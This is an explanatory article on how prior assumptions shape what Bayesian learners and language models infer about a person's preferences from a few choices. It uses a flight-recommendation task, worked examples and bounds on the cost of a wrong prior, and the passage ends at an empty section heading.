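# How prior assumptions about preferences affect what language models and Bayesian learners infer from a few choices

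## How are preferences inferred from choices, and where does the prior come in?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they choose. Economists and psychologists have long studied it, and AI assistants now have to do it too. For example, a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) that books someone's trips sees a few of their choices and has to guess what else they would choose. A few choices are rarely enough to determine what someone wants, so any learner, whether a statistical program or a language model, starts from some assumption about which preferences are likely.

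*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustration with three flights. The first takes 5 hours 20 minutes with one stop and costs $290, the second takes 10 hours 45 minutes with two stops and costs $150, and the third takes 5 hours 5 minutes with one stop and costs $370. Suppose a traveller books the $150 flight. The traveller may want to save money, enjoy long flights, like to break up a journey with stops, or dislike long flights but dislike high prices more. Most people would guess that the traveller wants to save money. Since the booking fits all of these explanations, that guess must come from what people already believed about travellers.

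### Bayes' rule

A reward function is a rule that scores each option by how much a person wants it. Here it is a set of weights, one for each feature of a flight. Write φ(o) for the feature values of option o and θ for the weights. The reward of the option is then

r(o) = θ · φ(o),

which means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. A negative weight on price describes someone who wants to pay less.

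A Bayesian learner does not commit itself to one reward function. It spreads probability over all the candidates. The prior, P(θ), is the probability it gives to each candidate before seeing any choice. The likelihood, P(c | θ, O), is the probability that a person with weights θ picks option c from the set of options O. The posterior, P(θ | c, O), is the probability of each candidate once the choice is in. Bayes' rule connects the three:

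P(θ | c, O) = P(c | θ, O) × P(θ) / P(c | O)

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all candidates, and it only makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. To predict a choice c′ from a new set O′, the learner works out what each candidate implies and averages the answers, with the posterior as weights:

P(c′ | O′, c, O) = Σ P(c′ | θ, O′) × P(θ | c, O), summed over all θ

When a second choice arrives, the learner repeats the update, using the first posterior as the new prior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) write the rule in this round-by-round form in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. The likelihoods multiply, so the order of the choices doesn't affect the result.

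The posterior odds between two candidate preferences equal their prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods. If both explain the choice equally well, that ratio is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

### Two models of how people choose

The likelihood depends on how reliably people act on their preferences. The strict likelihood assumes that they always take the best option, so it is 1 if c has the highest reward in the set and 0 otherwise. A choice then rules out every candidate that would have led to a different choice, and the posterior is the prior over the remaining candidates, rescaled to add up to 1.

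The softmax likelihood assumes only that people choose better options more often:

P(c | θ, O) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(o)), summed over the options o in O

The number β sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0, all options are equally likely and a choice carries no information. As β grows, the formula approaches the strict rule. Economists derive the same formula from a model that *Agentic-Priors* (2026) sets out. In this model, the value of an option to a person is a weighted sum of its features plus a random error, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, the softmax formula gives the probability of each choice.

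The table applies both rules to the $150 booking, using an invented prior over just three candidates, each with a single weight of size 1. Price is scaled from 0 at $100 to 1 at $1,000, and duration from 0 at half an hour to 1 at 20 hours. β is 10.

| The traveller wants | Prior | Strict likelihood | Strict posterior | Softmax likelihood | Softmax posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a low price | 60% | 100% | 85.7% | 77.1% | 82.5% |
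| a short flight | 30% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| a long flight | 10% | 100% | 14.3% | 89.5% | 16.0% |

Suppose the next choice is between a five-hour flight for $200 and a twelve-hour flight for $300. Under the strict rule, the learner assigns a probability of 85.7% to the five-hour flight. If it had started with equal probabilities for the three candidates, that figure would be 50% after the same booking. Under softmax, equal starting probabilities would make a preference for long flights the most probable explanation of the booking, at about 53%, because the $150 flight stands out more for its length than for its price.

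The right rule depends on the chooser. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then to pick flights in line with them. Only about 60% of the picks matched their stated preferences, compared with 33% for random picking. With people like that, a single slip under the strict rule sets the probability of the true reward function to zero, and no later choice can raise it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this argument for soft likelihoods in *Preference Construction*. They use the two-option form of softmax, the Bradley–Terry model, so that a mistaken answer lowers the probability of the true preferences without excluding them. Each choice then provides less information, and in their account the posterior stays close to the prior while comparisons are few.

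### Where the approach comes from

Decision analysts turned to priors because full interviews took too long. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) concerns prenatal testing, where the right decision depends on how a woman weighs the risk of a miscarriage against the chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians often used one "universal" set of values for all patients, which led to the advice that every woman over 35 take a test. Chajewska and colleagues instead treated each woman's utility function (an older name for a reward function) as a draw from a distribution, which they estimated from a database of 51 women and used as the prior for the next patient.

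Their program then asked only the questions most likely to improve the decision. In a model with 108 possible outcomes, it needed two to four questions on average, depending on the woman's age, or six to nine under a stricter stopping rule. The test favoured the prior, because the test cases came from the same database as the women whose data was used to build it.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Bayes' rule to the wider problem of recovering a reward function from an expert's actions over many steps. They argued that behaviour usually contains too little information to identify a single reward function, and they used a softmax likelihood. They also listed priors for different situations, such as a flat prior for a learner that knows nothing beforehand and a prior that peaks at zero for problems where few states carry any reward.

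They show that an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, which returns a single reward function without using Bayes' rule, gives the same answer as a Bayesian learner that has a prior peaked at zero and reports only the most probable reward function. This holds when the expert acts optimally and the learner knows the expert's whole policy. So a learner can behave as if it had a prior even though nobody specified one.

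The flight example comes from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), in which pairs of crowd workers played a booking game. One player received a reward function with eight random weights and described the flight it favoured among three. The other player, who could not see the function, had to book that flight. Lin and colleagues wanted to infer the reward function from the wording as well as the flight, partly because a choice alone cannot distinguish between reward functions that favour the same option. They had drawn the weights uniformly, so they gave their model a uniform prior, which assigns every candidate reward function the same probability. They left modelling a "natural prior", such as people's liking for cheap flights, to future work.

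Later studies have kept using the domain. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) uses the eight-feature version. Qiu and colleagues cut the features to four and removed the descriptions, so choices are the only evidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues and *Value of Information* (2026) also use flight tasks of this kind.

### The flight recommendation task

In the version by Qiu and colleagues, a flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. Each feature takes one of eleven evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, except for stops, which has three. That makes 3 × 11³ = 3,993 possible flights, which a language model reads as ordinary text. A simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature. A weight of −1 on duration means a strong preference for short flights, 0.5 a weak preference for long ones, and 0 indifference. Four weights with five values each give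 625 possible users, or 624 after Qiu and colleagues drop the one who is indifferent to everything.

A session lasts five rounds. In each round, the user and the assistant see the same three flights, and the assistant recommends one. The user then says whether the recommendation was right and which flight was correct. Users always choose the flight with the highest reward and break ties at random. After every round, Qiu and colleagues test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without giving it feedback. The score is the share of these sets in which the recommendation matches the user's choice, and random guessing scores 33%.

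One of their users cares strongly about leaving early (−1), weakly about a short flight (−0.5), and not at all about stops or price. One set offers this user:

- a half-hour flight at 5:12 pm for $190
- a twelve-hour flight at 3:36 pm for $460
- a ten-hour flight at 10 pm for $640

With 6 am as 0 and 10 pm as 1 on the departure scale, the rewards are −0.7, −0.9 and −1.25, and the user takes the first flight, which is also the cheapest. From a second set, the user again takes the cheapest flight, a 7:36 am departure for $100. Only the third choice rules out a traveller who simply wants the lowest price, because the user takes a 6 am flight for $370 over a 10 pm flight for $280. Of the human participants who had to predict this third choice, 60% named the $280 flight.

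The Bayesian Assistant is the standard of comparison in this task. With only 624 candidates, a computer can apply Bayes' rule to each one. The assistant starts from a uniform prior of 1/624 each and uses the strict likelihood, which suits users who never make mistakes. To recommend a flight, it averages the weights of the remaining candidates, in proportion to each candidate's probability, and picks the flight that scores highest under this posterior mean. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a flight's score under the average weights equals its average score over all candidates. The rule therefore maximises expected reward, and Ramachandran and Amir proved a more general version of this result for sequences of actions.

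All 624 users occur equally often in the tests, so the assistant's uniform prior exactly matches the population distribution, which is how often each reward function occurs among the people the learner meets. No real booking service has this advantage, because real travellers are not spread evenly across reward functions.

A learner that always recommended the flight the user was most likely to choose could in principle score somewhat higher than the assistant, although Qiu and colleagues describe the assistant as the best performance one can expect from any system. They score matches with the user's choice, but the assistant recommends the flight with the highest expected reward, which is not always the one the user is most likely to choose. Suppose the posterior gives 60% probability to a weight of −0.5 on price and 40% to a weight of +1. The average weight is +0.1, so between two flights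 that differ only in price, the assistant recommends the more expensive one, although the user is more likely to want the cheaper one.

### Why five rounds do not settle the matter

The Bayesian Assistant matches the user's choice in 58% of the new sets after one round and in 81% after five, well above the rates for the language models that Qiu and colleagues tested without further training. It doesn't reach 100% because five choices, each among three flights, cannot provide enough information to identify every user's preferences.

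Under the strict rule, the 624 candidates represent only 544 distinct reward functions. Doubling all the weights doubles every flight's score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the weights (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and (−1, −1, −1, −1) lead to the same choice from every set. Each of the 3⁴ − 1 = 80 candidates whose weights are all −0.5, 0 or 0.5 has a doubled version among the 624, which leaves 624 − 80 = 544. A prior that is uniform over the 624 therefore gives 80 of the 544 twice the probability of each of the others. Under softmax, doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the two versions describe people of different reliability.

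Five choices from three options each can produce at most 3⁵ = 243 different histories. Leaving ties aside, each of the 544 reward functions produces one of these histories, so at most 242 functions could have a unique history. At least 302, more than half, would share a history with at least one other function. Letting the assistant choose each option set based on earlier answers would not raise the limit, because every round still has only three outcomes. A sixth round would raise it to 729, but that would be enough to distinguish all 544 functions only if every option set split the remaining candidates almost perfectly, which random sets do not do.

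Better option sets do help the assistant infer a particular user's preferences. In a separate experiment, Qiu and colleagues used the user's true weights to select sets on which the choice would be highly informative, and the assistant's accuracy was close to perfect after five rounds. This result is compatible with the count, because such sets distinguish one user from the others but leave many of the others hard to tell apart. Selecting the sets this way also requires the user's true weights, which no assistant knows at the start.

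An assistant can do well without identifying the user's reward function, because reward functions that predict the same five choices often predict the same sixth. When their predictions for the sixth differ, the first five choices give no reason to favour one over another, so the recommendation depends on their prior probabilities.

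## How far can a prior steer the conclusion after only a few choices?

The flight task cannot show what a wrong prior does, because the Bayesian Assistant's prior matches its users exactly. An invented example with two types of traveller can. Price-minded travellers prefer a cheap flight, and time-minded travellers prefer a fast one. Every round offers one cheap, slow flight and one expensive, fast flight, and each traveller picks the flight that suits their type with probability 0.8. Under the softmax rule, this means that β times the difference in reward between the two flights is ln 4, or about 1.4.

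Suppose that a learner starts at 99 to 1 in favour of "price-minded" and then meets a time-minded traveller.

### Ninety-nine to one against the truth

A time-minded traveller is four times as likely as a price-minded one to pick the fast flight (0.8 against 0.2). Every fast flight therefore multiplies the odds of "time-minded" by four. After n fast flights in a row, the learner's probability that the traveller is time-minded is

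4ⁿ / (4ⁿ + 99)

For n = 3 this is 64/163, or 0.39. The table compares this learner with one that starts at even odds.

| Fast flights in a row | Probability of "time-minded", starting at 1 to 99 | Probability of "time-minded", starting at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.999 |

The even-odds learner reaches 0.8 after one choice, and the other learner needs five to pass that level. We can measure the strength of the other learner's prior by the number of fast flights needed to bring it to even odds, which is ln 99 / ln 4, or about 3.3. Making the prior odds ten times more lopsided adds only 1.7 choices. The traveller's reliability matters more. If travellers followed their type with probability 0.95, the same prior would be equal to about 1.6 choices, and at 0.6 it would be equal to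 about 11.

The table also shows a favourable case for the learner, because it assumes that all the choices agree. A time-minded traveller picks five fast flights in a row only 33% of the time. One slow flight cancels one fast flight, so four fast flights and one slow one leave the learner's probability for "time-minded" at 0.39, the same as after three fast flights. After five choices, the learner therefore considers "time-minded" the more probable type for only a third of time-minded travellers, compared with 94% for the even-odds learner.

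### When the strong prior pays

A strong prior may still be better if most travellers really are price-minded. Let q be the share of price-minded travellers. Each learner guesses the type to which it assigns the higher probability, and its score is the share of travellers whose type it guesses correctly.

After one choice, the even-odds learner guesses the type that the choice suggests and correctly identifies 80% of each type. The 99-to-1 learner guesses "price-minded" whatever the traveller picks, so it is right about the share q of travellers who are price-minded. It does better than the even-odds learner if q is above 80%.

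After three choices, the even-odds learner follows the majority, which is correct with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The 99-to-1 learner still guesses "price-minded" every time, because even three fast flights raise its probability that the traveler prefers speed to only 0.39. It is therefore right only as often as travelers are price-minded, so that share, q, must be above 89.6% for it to be more accurate than the learner with an even prior.

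After five choices, the majority is correct with probability 0.942. The 99-to-1 learner now guesses "time-minded" if all five flights were fast. That makes it right about 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% of price-minded travellers and 0.8⁵ = 32.8% of time-minded ones. The two learners break even when

q × 0.9997 + (1 − q) × 0.3277 = 0.9421

which gives q = 0.6144 / 0.6720, or 91.4%.

The threshold doesn't rise steadily, because an even number of choices can produce a tie, which the even-odds learner breaks with a coin flip. The fourth choice therefore adds nothing to that learner's accuracy, but it lets the 99-to-1 learner start to recognise some time-minded travellers. The threshold is 80% after two choices and about 83% after four. The figures also depend somewhat on the scoring rule. Under log-loss on the traveller's type (minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the true type),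 the thresholds after one, three and five choices are about 87%, 88% and 89%.

A prior can be useful without being accurate. If 95% of travellers are price-minded, a learner that assumes 99% is overconfident but still beats one that starts at even odds. But a milder prior is much safer. If 90% of travellers are price-minded, then after five choices a learner that starts at 9 to 1 guesses 96.8% of types correctly, the even-odds learner 94.2% and the 99-to-1 learner 93.2%. The 9-to-1 learner beats the even-odds learner whenever more than 80% of travellers are price-minded, whether after one, three or five choices. The two disagree only when fast flights outnumber slow ones by exactly one. Such a record multiplies the odds of "time-minded" by four, so "price-minded" is still the better guess if price-minded travellers outnumber the others by more than four to one.

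Statisticians know a similar result for estimating a number. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, review work by Samaniego and Reneau on an estimate that gives weight a to the data and weight 1 − a to a prior guess. Let σ² be the variance of the estimate from the data alone, and let Δ be the squared error of the prior guess divided by σ². The combined estimate has a mean squared error of a²σ² + (1 − a)²Δσ². This is smaller than σ² exactly when

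Δ < (1 + a) / (1 − a)

With 80% of the weight on the data, the right-hand side is 9, so the prior guess does harm only if it is more than three standard deviations from the truth. Neath and Langenfeld conclude that using a prior hurts only someone who is both "misguided" (has a poor guess) and "stubborn" (gives it too much weight). The 99-to-1 learner is both when it meets a time-minded traveller. The 9-to-1 learner also expects the wrong type, but five choices are usually enough to correct its conclusion.

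### What a wrong prior can cost one user

The example has only two types, but a limit on the damage holds for any number of reward functions. It limits how much more log-loss the learner incurs on the user's choices than someone who knows the user's reward function θ* from the start. Before each choice, the learner assigns each option a probability, and its log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the option the user took.

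The probability that the learner gives to a whole series of choices is an average over all candidates, weighted by the prior:

M(c₁…cₙ) = Σ P(θ) × P(c₁…cₙ | θ), summed over all θ

None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for θ*:

M(c₁…cₙ) ≥ P(θ*) × P(c₁…cₙ | θ*)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log M(c₁…cₙ) ≤ −log P(c₁…cₙ | θ*) + log(1 / P(θ*))

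The left side is the learner's total log-loss, because the probability of the series is the product of the round-by-round probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The first term on the right is the total log-loss of someone who knows θ*. The learner's extra loss is therefore at most log(1 / P(θ*)), however many choices it sees. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* derives further bounds from the same inequality.

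By Bayes' rule, the extra loss up to any point is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of θ*'s posterior probability to its prior probability. Since a posterior probability cannot exceed 1, the extra loss is at most the logarithm of 1 divided by the prior probability.

For the time-minded traveller, the learner's total extra loss is at most ln 100, or 4.61. If the traveller picks five fast flights, the extra losses in the five rounds are 1.36, 1.28, 1.04, 0.61 and 0.23, which add up to 4.51. Nearly all of the loss that the prior can cause on this record has therefore occurred by the fifth choice. The even-odds learner can lose at most ln 2, or 0.69, in total. Such a limit is reassuring for a service that will see thousands of choices from the same person, but less so for one that will see only five, because it has no later rounds with smaller losses.

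The limit guarantees little over a short session, as the flight task shows. The Bayesian Assistant starts with a uniform prior over 624 users, so its extra log-loss is at most ln 624, or about 6.4. A learner that always gave each flight a probability of one third would have a total log-loss of 5 × ln 3, or about 5.5, over the five rounds. The guarantee is therefore weaker than what random guessing achieves, although the assistant itself does far better than guessing.

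Hutter also converts the limit into a number of wrong predictions. If the user always takes the best option, a learner that predicts the choice it considers most probable makes at most 2 × ln(1 / P(θ*)) mistakes on average, however long the series, where P(θ*) is the prior probability of the true reward function. For a prior probability of 1%, that is 9.2 mistakes. The result requires that predictions have no influence on what happens next, as in the flight task. The true reward function must also be among the candidates, because the limit is infinite if its prior probability is zero.

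Averaging over users gives a way to rank priors. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, study neural networks that learn from many related prediction tasks. They show that the predictor with the lowest expected log-loss is the average over tasks weighted by how often each task occurs. Here this means that the best prior on average is the population distribution. The average extra loss from using another prior is at most the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the population distribution to that prior:

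KL = Σ (population share of θ) × log(population share of θ / prior probability of θ)

If 90% of travellers are price-minded, this comes to 0.14 for the 99-to-1 prior and 0.37 for even odds. The learner with the strong prior does better on this measure, even though it guesses fewer travellers' types correctly after five choices, because most travellers are price-minded and it predicts their early choices very well.

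### How far two learners differ on average

A different kind of guarantee compares two learners that use the same likelihood but have different priors, P and P′, where P is the population distribution. The total variation distance between the priors, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. With two types, it is the difference between the two priors' probabilities of "time-minded".

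The result is that the posteriors of the two learners, averaged over the choices that users from the population make, differ by at most 2 × TV. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove it by comparing three ways of producing a pair that consists of a reward function and a series of choices:

- *The P process* draws a reward function from P and then draws choices from a user who has it.
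- *The P′ process* does the same, but draws the reward function from P′.
- *The mixed process* draws the choices as the P process does, and then draws a reward function from the posterior that the P′ learner would form after seeing them.

The P process and the P′ process differ only in their first step, so the distance between them is TV.

The P′ process and the mixed process have the same posterior for any given choices. They differ only in how often each series of choices occurs, and those frequencies differ by no more than the P and P′ processes do. The distance between the P′ process and the mixed process is therefore again at most TV.

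The P process and the mixed process produce any given series of choices with the same probability and differ only in the posterior. The distance between them is therefore the average difference between the two learners' posteriors. The P process is at most TV from the P′ process, which is at most TV from the mixed process, so the average difference is at most 2 × TV.

Suppose that 3% of travellers are time-minded, but the learner assumes 1%. The TV between the two priors is then 0.02, so the learner's posterior differs from that of a learner with the right prior by at most 0.04 on average. After three choices, the actual average difference is about 0.016. But if a traveller picks three fast flights, the learner with the right prior puts the probability that the traveller is time-minded at 0.66, and the other learner puts it at 0.39. The two-percentage-point gap between the priors has become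 a 27-point gap between the posteriors. The average stays small because only 2.3% of travellers pick three fast flights.

Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, give a limit for one fixed set of observations instead of an average. It depends on what they call the evidence, the average likelihood of the observations under the prior, here rescaled so that the best-fitting candidate has a likelihood of 1. The posteriors differ by at most

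(TV + half the difference between the two evidence values) / (the larger evidence value)

For three fast flights, the evidence is 0.045 under the right prior and 0.025 under the other, so the limit is 0.66, compared with an actual difference of 0.27. The division by the evidence matters most. When the observed choices are unlikely under both priors, the evidence is small, and dividing by it can turn a slight disagreement between the priors into a large one between the posteriors. Cvetković and Lie also prove lower limits that divide by the evidence, and they conclude that posteriors generally do become more sensitive to the prior as the evidence shrinks. A learner therefore depends most on the exact numbers in its prior when a user makes choices that were unlikely under that prior.

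### When the learner's own actions decide what it sees

In the flight task, users reveal the correct flight after every recommendation. Many real services get less feedback. A news site records whether a reader clicked on the article it showed, but gets no feedback on the articles it left out. Simchowitz and colleagues use such a site as their motivating example because it may have only a few chances to recommend something before the reader leaves.

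They study Thompson sampling, a common method for such problems. In each round, the learner draws one candidate at random from its posterior, takes the option that would be best if that candidate were true, and observes the reward. Candidates with a higher posterior probability guide its actions more often, but less probable ones sometimes do too.

Let H be the number of rounds, and let B be the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and the worst option. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that running Thompson sampling with a wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

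2 × H² × TV × B

compared with running it on the population distribution. The derivation builds on the limit for posteriors:

1. Given the same history, each learner's action depends on a single draw from its posterior. The probabilities of their actions therefore differ by no more than their posteriors do.
2. Averaged over histories, the posteriors differ by at most 2 × TV in every round.
3. Adding up H rounds, the chance that the two learners' histories have separated at some point is at most 2 × H × TV.
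4. Once they have separated, the learner with the wrong prior can fall behind by at most B per round, or H × B in total. Multiplying this by the chance of separation gives the result.

With five rounds, B = 1 and TV = 0.02, the bound on the loss is 1, and the largest possible loss is 5. At TV = 0.1 the bound is also 5, so it guarantees nothing. In general, the bound for H rounds is informative only if TV is below 1/(2H). It therefore covers only small errors in the prior, and the mismatch between 99 to 1 and even odds, where TV is 0.49, is too large.

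One factor of H arises because the learner's actions affect what it sees. If users revealed the right answer in every round, both learners would always have the same history, so an early difference in their actions could not grow. The same steps would then give a limit of 2 × H × TV × B, which is 0.2 instead of 1 in the five-round example.

Simchowitz and colleagues also show that no proof could remove the square in general. They construct a problem with a very large number of ordinary options, of which one is good and the rest are nearly worthless, plus one special option. The special option has a small probability ε of being the best of all. Otherwise its reward is low, but the exact amount reveals which ordinary option is the good one. A learner with the right prior tries the special option with a probability of about ε in each round, hoping that it is the best. Usually it is not, but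 from then on the learner knows where the good option is and collects a high reward in every remaining round. Summed over the rounds, this is worth about

ε × (H − 1) + ε × (H − 2) + … ≈ ε × H² / 2

The other learner's prior is only ε away in total variation, but it rules out the special option as the best. The learner never tries that option and earns almost nothing from guessing among the ordinary ones. Its loss is about a quarter of the upper limit, so the limit is tight up to a constant factor.

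Simchowitz and colleagues call the construction "rather contrived", and it needs many more options than rounds and an ε far below 1/H. Few recommendation problems contain an option whose low reward reveals which other option is best. The construction shows what can happen without further assumptions, but typical losses should be smaller. The theorem also depends on how the learner uses its posterior. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that if a learner always takes a certain option whenever its prior gives that option any chance of being best, a tiny change in the prior could completely change its behaviour. Their result extends to learners that base each action on n draws from the posterior, with the limit multiplied by n.

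*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) shows that, for Thompson sampling with K options whose rewards are independent and lie between 0 and 1, a wrong prior adds at most √(K/2 × KL) to the expected loss per round, where KL is the divergence between the correct and the assumed prior for an option. This limit does not grow with the number of rounds, H, whereas the limit from Simchowitz and colleagues is 2 × H × TV × B per round. The two results are compatible because, in the construction with the special option, the rewards are closely linked and the wrong prior gives zero probability to something that can happen, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

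The per-round loss need not shrink over time. If the prior wrongly makes an option look hopeless, the learner never tries it and so never collects the observations that would correct the mistake. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) makes the same point about priors that understate the best option's chance of being best, and notes that the standard guarantees for Thompson sampling assume diffuse priors. A learner that only watches someone choose doesn't have this problem, because it sees that person's choices whatever it believes.

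### Why a good average can hide a bad result

The limits of 2 × TV and 2 × H² × TV × B apply to the average loss over the population, which counts each type of user in proportion to its share. If a type makes up 1% of users, its own loss can be up to a hundred times the average, so an average loss of one percentage point is compatible with complete failure for that type.

The two-type example comes close to this extreme. Suppose that 99% of travellers are price-minded, so the 99-to-1 prior is exactly right. After three choices, the even-odds learner correctly identifies 89.6% of the travellers of each type. The 99-to-1 learner is correct for 99% of all travellers, which is the best any learner can do here, but it guesses that everyone is price-minded and so is wrong about every time-minded traveller.

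A learner whose prior leaves out time-minded travellers will treat every one of them as price-minded, however many choices it sees. Its TV from the population is still only 0.01. On average its posterior differs from the correct one by at most 0.02, and over five rounds of Thompson sampling it loses at most 0.5 × B, out of a possible 5 × B. Only the limit on log-loss for a single user, log(1 / P(θ*)), reveals the error, because it is infinite when the prior probability is zero.

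In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) study a choice between two options with two possible models of the rewards, each of which could represent a type of user. They analyze how much reward Thompson sampling loses over T rounds when the true model has prior probability p. The worst-case loss grows in proportion to √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Reducing p from 50% to 1% therefore multiplies the worst-case loss by about seven. Their proof of the lower bound for small p requires at least 1/p rounds, or 100 rounds when p is 1%. According to Liu and Li, a strong prior can substantially reduce the average loss but makes the loss very large if the true model has a low prior probability.

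Their proof uses a property of Bayes' rule that also holds for a learner that only watches. Take the posterior probability of the true type and divide 1 by it. Averaged over the choices that a user of that type might make, the result never changes. For the time-minded traveller it starts at 1/0.01 = 100. After one choice, the posterior is 4/103 if the flight was fast and 1/397 if it was slow, and the average is

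0.8 × 103/4 + 0.2 × 397 = 20.6 + 79.4 = 100

It remains 100 after any number of choices. Most time-minded travellers move the learner towards the truth, but a few make untypical choices early on and leave it more convinced of the wrong type than it was at the start. If a time-minded traveller picks the slow flight first, the odds in favour of the wrong type rise to 396 to 1, and the learner then needs to see more than four fast flights in a row to reach even odds.

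## Is there a neutral prior, and do more choices always correct a bad one?

A Bayesian learner can't avoid the harm a strong prior can do by starting without one, because Bayes' rule requires a starting probability for every candidate. The usual substitute is a uniform prior, which Qiu and colleagues call "uninformed". It is based on the principle of indifference, the principle that someone with no reason to consider one possibility likelier than another should give them equal probabilities.

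### What a uniform prior assumes

Of the 624 simulated users in the flight task, 250 want shorter flights, 250 want longer ones and 124 don't care. A learner with the uniform prior therefore starts with a 40% probability that the user wants a longer flight. It also treats a preference for long, expensive flights with many stops as just as likely as a preference for short, cheap and direct ones, at 6.4% each. Few travelers would agree, and Qiu and colleagues point out that some preferences, such as one for lower prices, may be more common than others.

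The assumptions also depend on how the learner lists the candidates. The 624 users have 624 sets of weights but only 544 distinct reward functions, because 80 of the functions appear twice. Those 80 belong to users who care equally strongly about every feature that matters to them. Such users get 25.6% of the probability if it is spread evenly over the sets of weights, and 14.7% if it is spread evenly over the functions. Both priors are uniform, and the principle of indifference gives no reason to choose one over the other.

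The conflict is worse for continuous quantities, where a uniform prior over one description of a preference can favour some values under an equivalent description. Suppose a learner knows only that an hour of travel time is worth between $10 and $100 to a traveller. A uniform prior over dollars per hour gives a 67% probability that the value is above $40. But the same preference can be written as the number of minutes worth one dollar, which lies between 0.6 and 6. A uniform prior over minutes per dollar gives only a 17% probability that an hour is worth more than $40.

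### Why a symmetric prior can do worse than guessing

A prior that treats both directions of every preference alike can predict choices less accurately than random guessing. *Agentic-Priors* tests one that draws each weight independently from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero. Before seeing any choice, a learner with this prior correctly predicted 25.8% of the choices in Swissmetro, a Swiss survey on intercity travel, compared with 35% for random guessing. On LPMC, a record of real trips in London, it correctly predicted 21.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

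Under the prior, the average weight on every feature is zero, so all options have the same expected reward. But the learner predicts the option the traveller is most likely to choose, and the options are not equally likely to be chosen. *Agentic-Priors* explains that averaging predictions over a zero-mean prior favours options with extreme feature values.

In an invented example, three ways of making a trip take 30, 45 and 180 minutes and are otherwise identical. The learner assigns equal prior probability to the traveller's reward falling or rising by 1 for every half-hour of travel, and it uses the softmax rule with β = 1.

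| Travel time | Probability of being chosen if the traveller dislikes travel time | If the traveller likes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 62.0% | 0.7% | 31.3% |
| 45 minutes | 37.6% | 1.1% | 19.3% |
| 180 minutes | 0.4% | 98.2% | 49.3% |

The learner predicts the three-hour option because that option gets almost all the probability if the traveller likes travel time, while the two quick options split it if the traveller doesn't. Nearly all real travellers dislike travel time, so the prediction is nearly always wrong. A random guess would pick one of the two quick options two times out of three.

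The problem cannot arise with only two options. Reversing the sign of every weight swaps the two choice probabilities, and a symmetric prior makes both versions of the weights equally likely, so each option averages 50%. Consistent with this, the zero-mean prior scored 48.5% and 51.0% on the two datasets with two options per question. On the other three datasets, which have three options, it scored between 33.6% and 36.3%. This suggests that having three options is not enough to produce the effect, and that the options must also include outlying ones that people avoid.

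### What other priors assume

The width of a Gaussian prior is also an assumption, because under softmax larger weights mean more consistent choices. For example, two options might differ by one unit in a single feature, again with β = 1. If the standard deviation of the weight is 1, the learner thinks there is a 0.3% chance that the traveller picks the same option at least 95% of the time. If it is 10, the chance is 77%. A learner with the wider prior therefore expects people to be almost perfectly consistent, even though that prior looks more cautious.

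A sparse prior concentrates probability on weights near zero, so the learner assumes that most features don't matter to most people. Ramachandran and Amir's prior for problems with few rewarding states is sparse. The choice of prior matters when a decision has several possible explanations. Suppose a traveller picks a flight that beats its rival by 1 unit on price and 0.8 units on duration, and the learner looks for the most probable weights that give this flight a lead of exactly 1 in reward. With a Gaussian prior, those weights are about 0.61 on price and 0.49 on duration, so the learner concludes that the traveller cares about both features. With a Laplace prior, a common sparse prior, the weights are 1 on price and 0 on duration, so the learner concludes that only price matters.

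A population-fitted prior takes the average weights, their spread and their correlations from the choices of earlier users. If people who want cheap flights also tend to tolerate stops, the learner can infer something about stops from a single choice of a cheap flight. The independent Gaussian prior assumes there are no such correlations. According to *Agentic-Priors*, the earlier users must come from the same population as the new one and must have done a comparable task with compatible features. The shape of the distribution also matters. If half of the population wants to leave early and the other half late, a single Gaussian is centred on people who don't mind when they leave, although there may be hardly any such people.

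A uniform prior is still a useful baseline because anyone can reproduce it. But it describes travellers' preferences poorly, and a learner that uses it makes an assumption about what they want.

### When the evidence outweighs the prior

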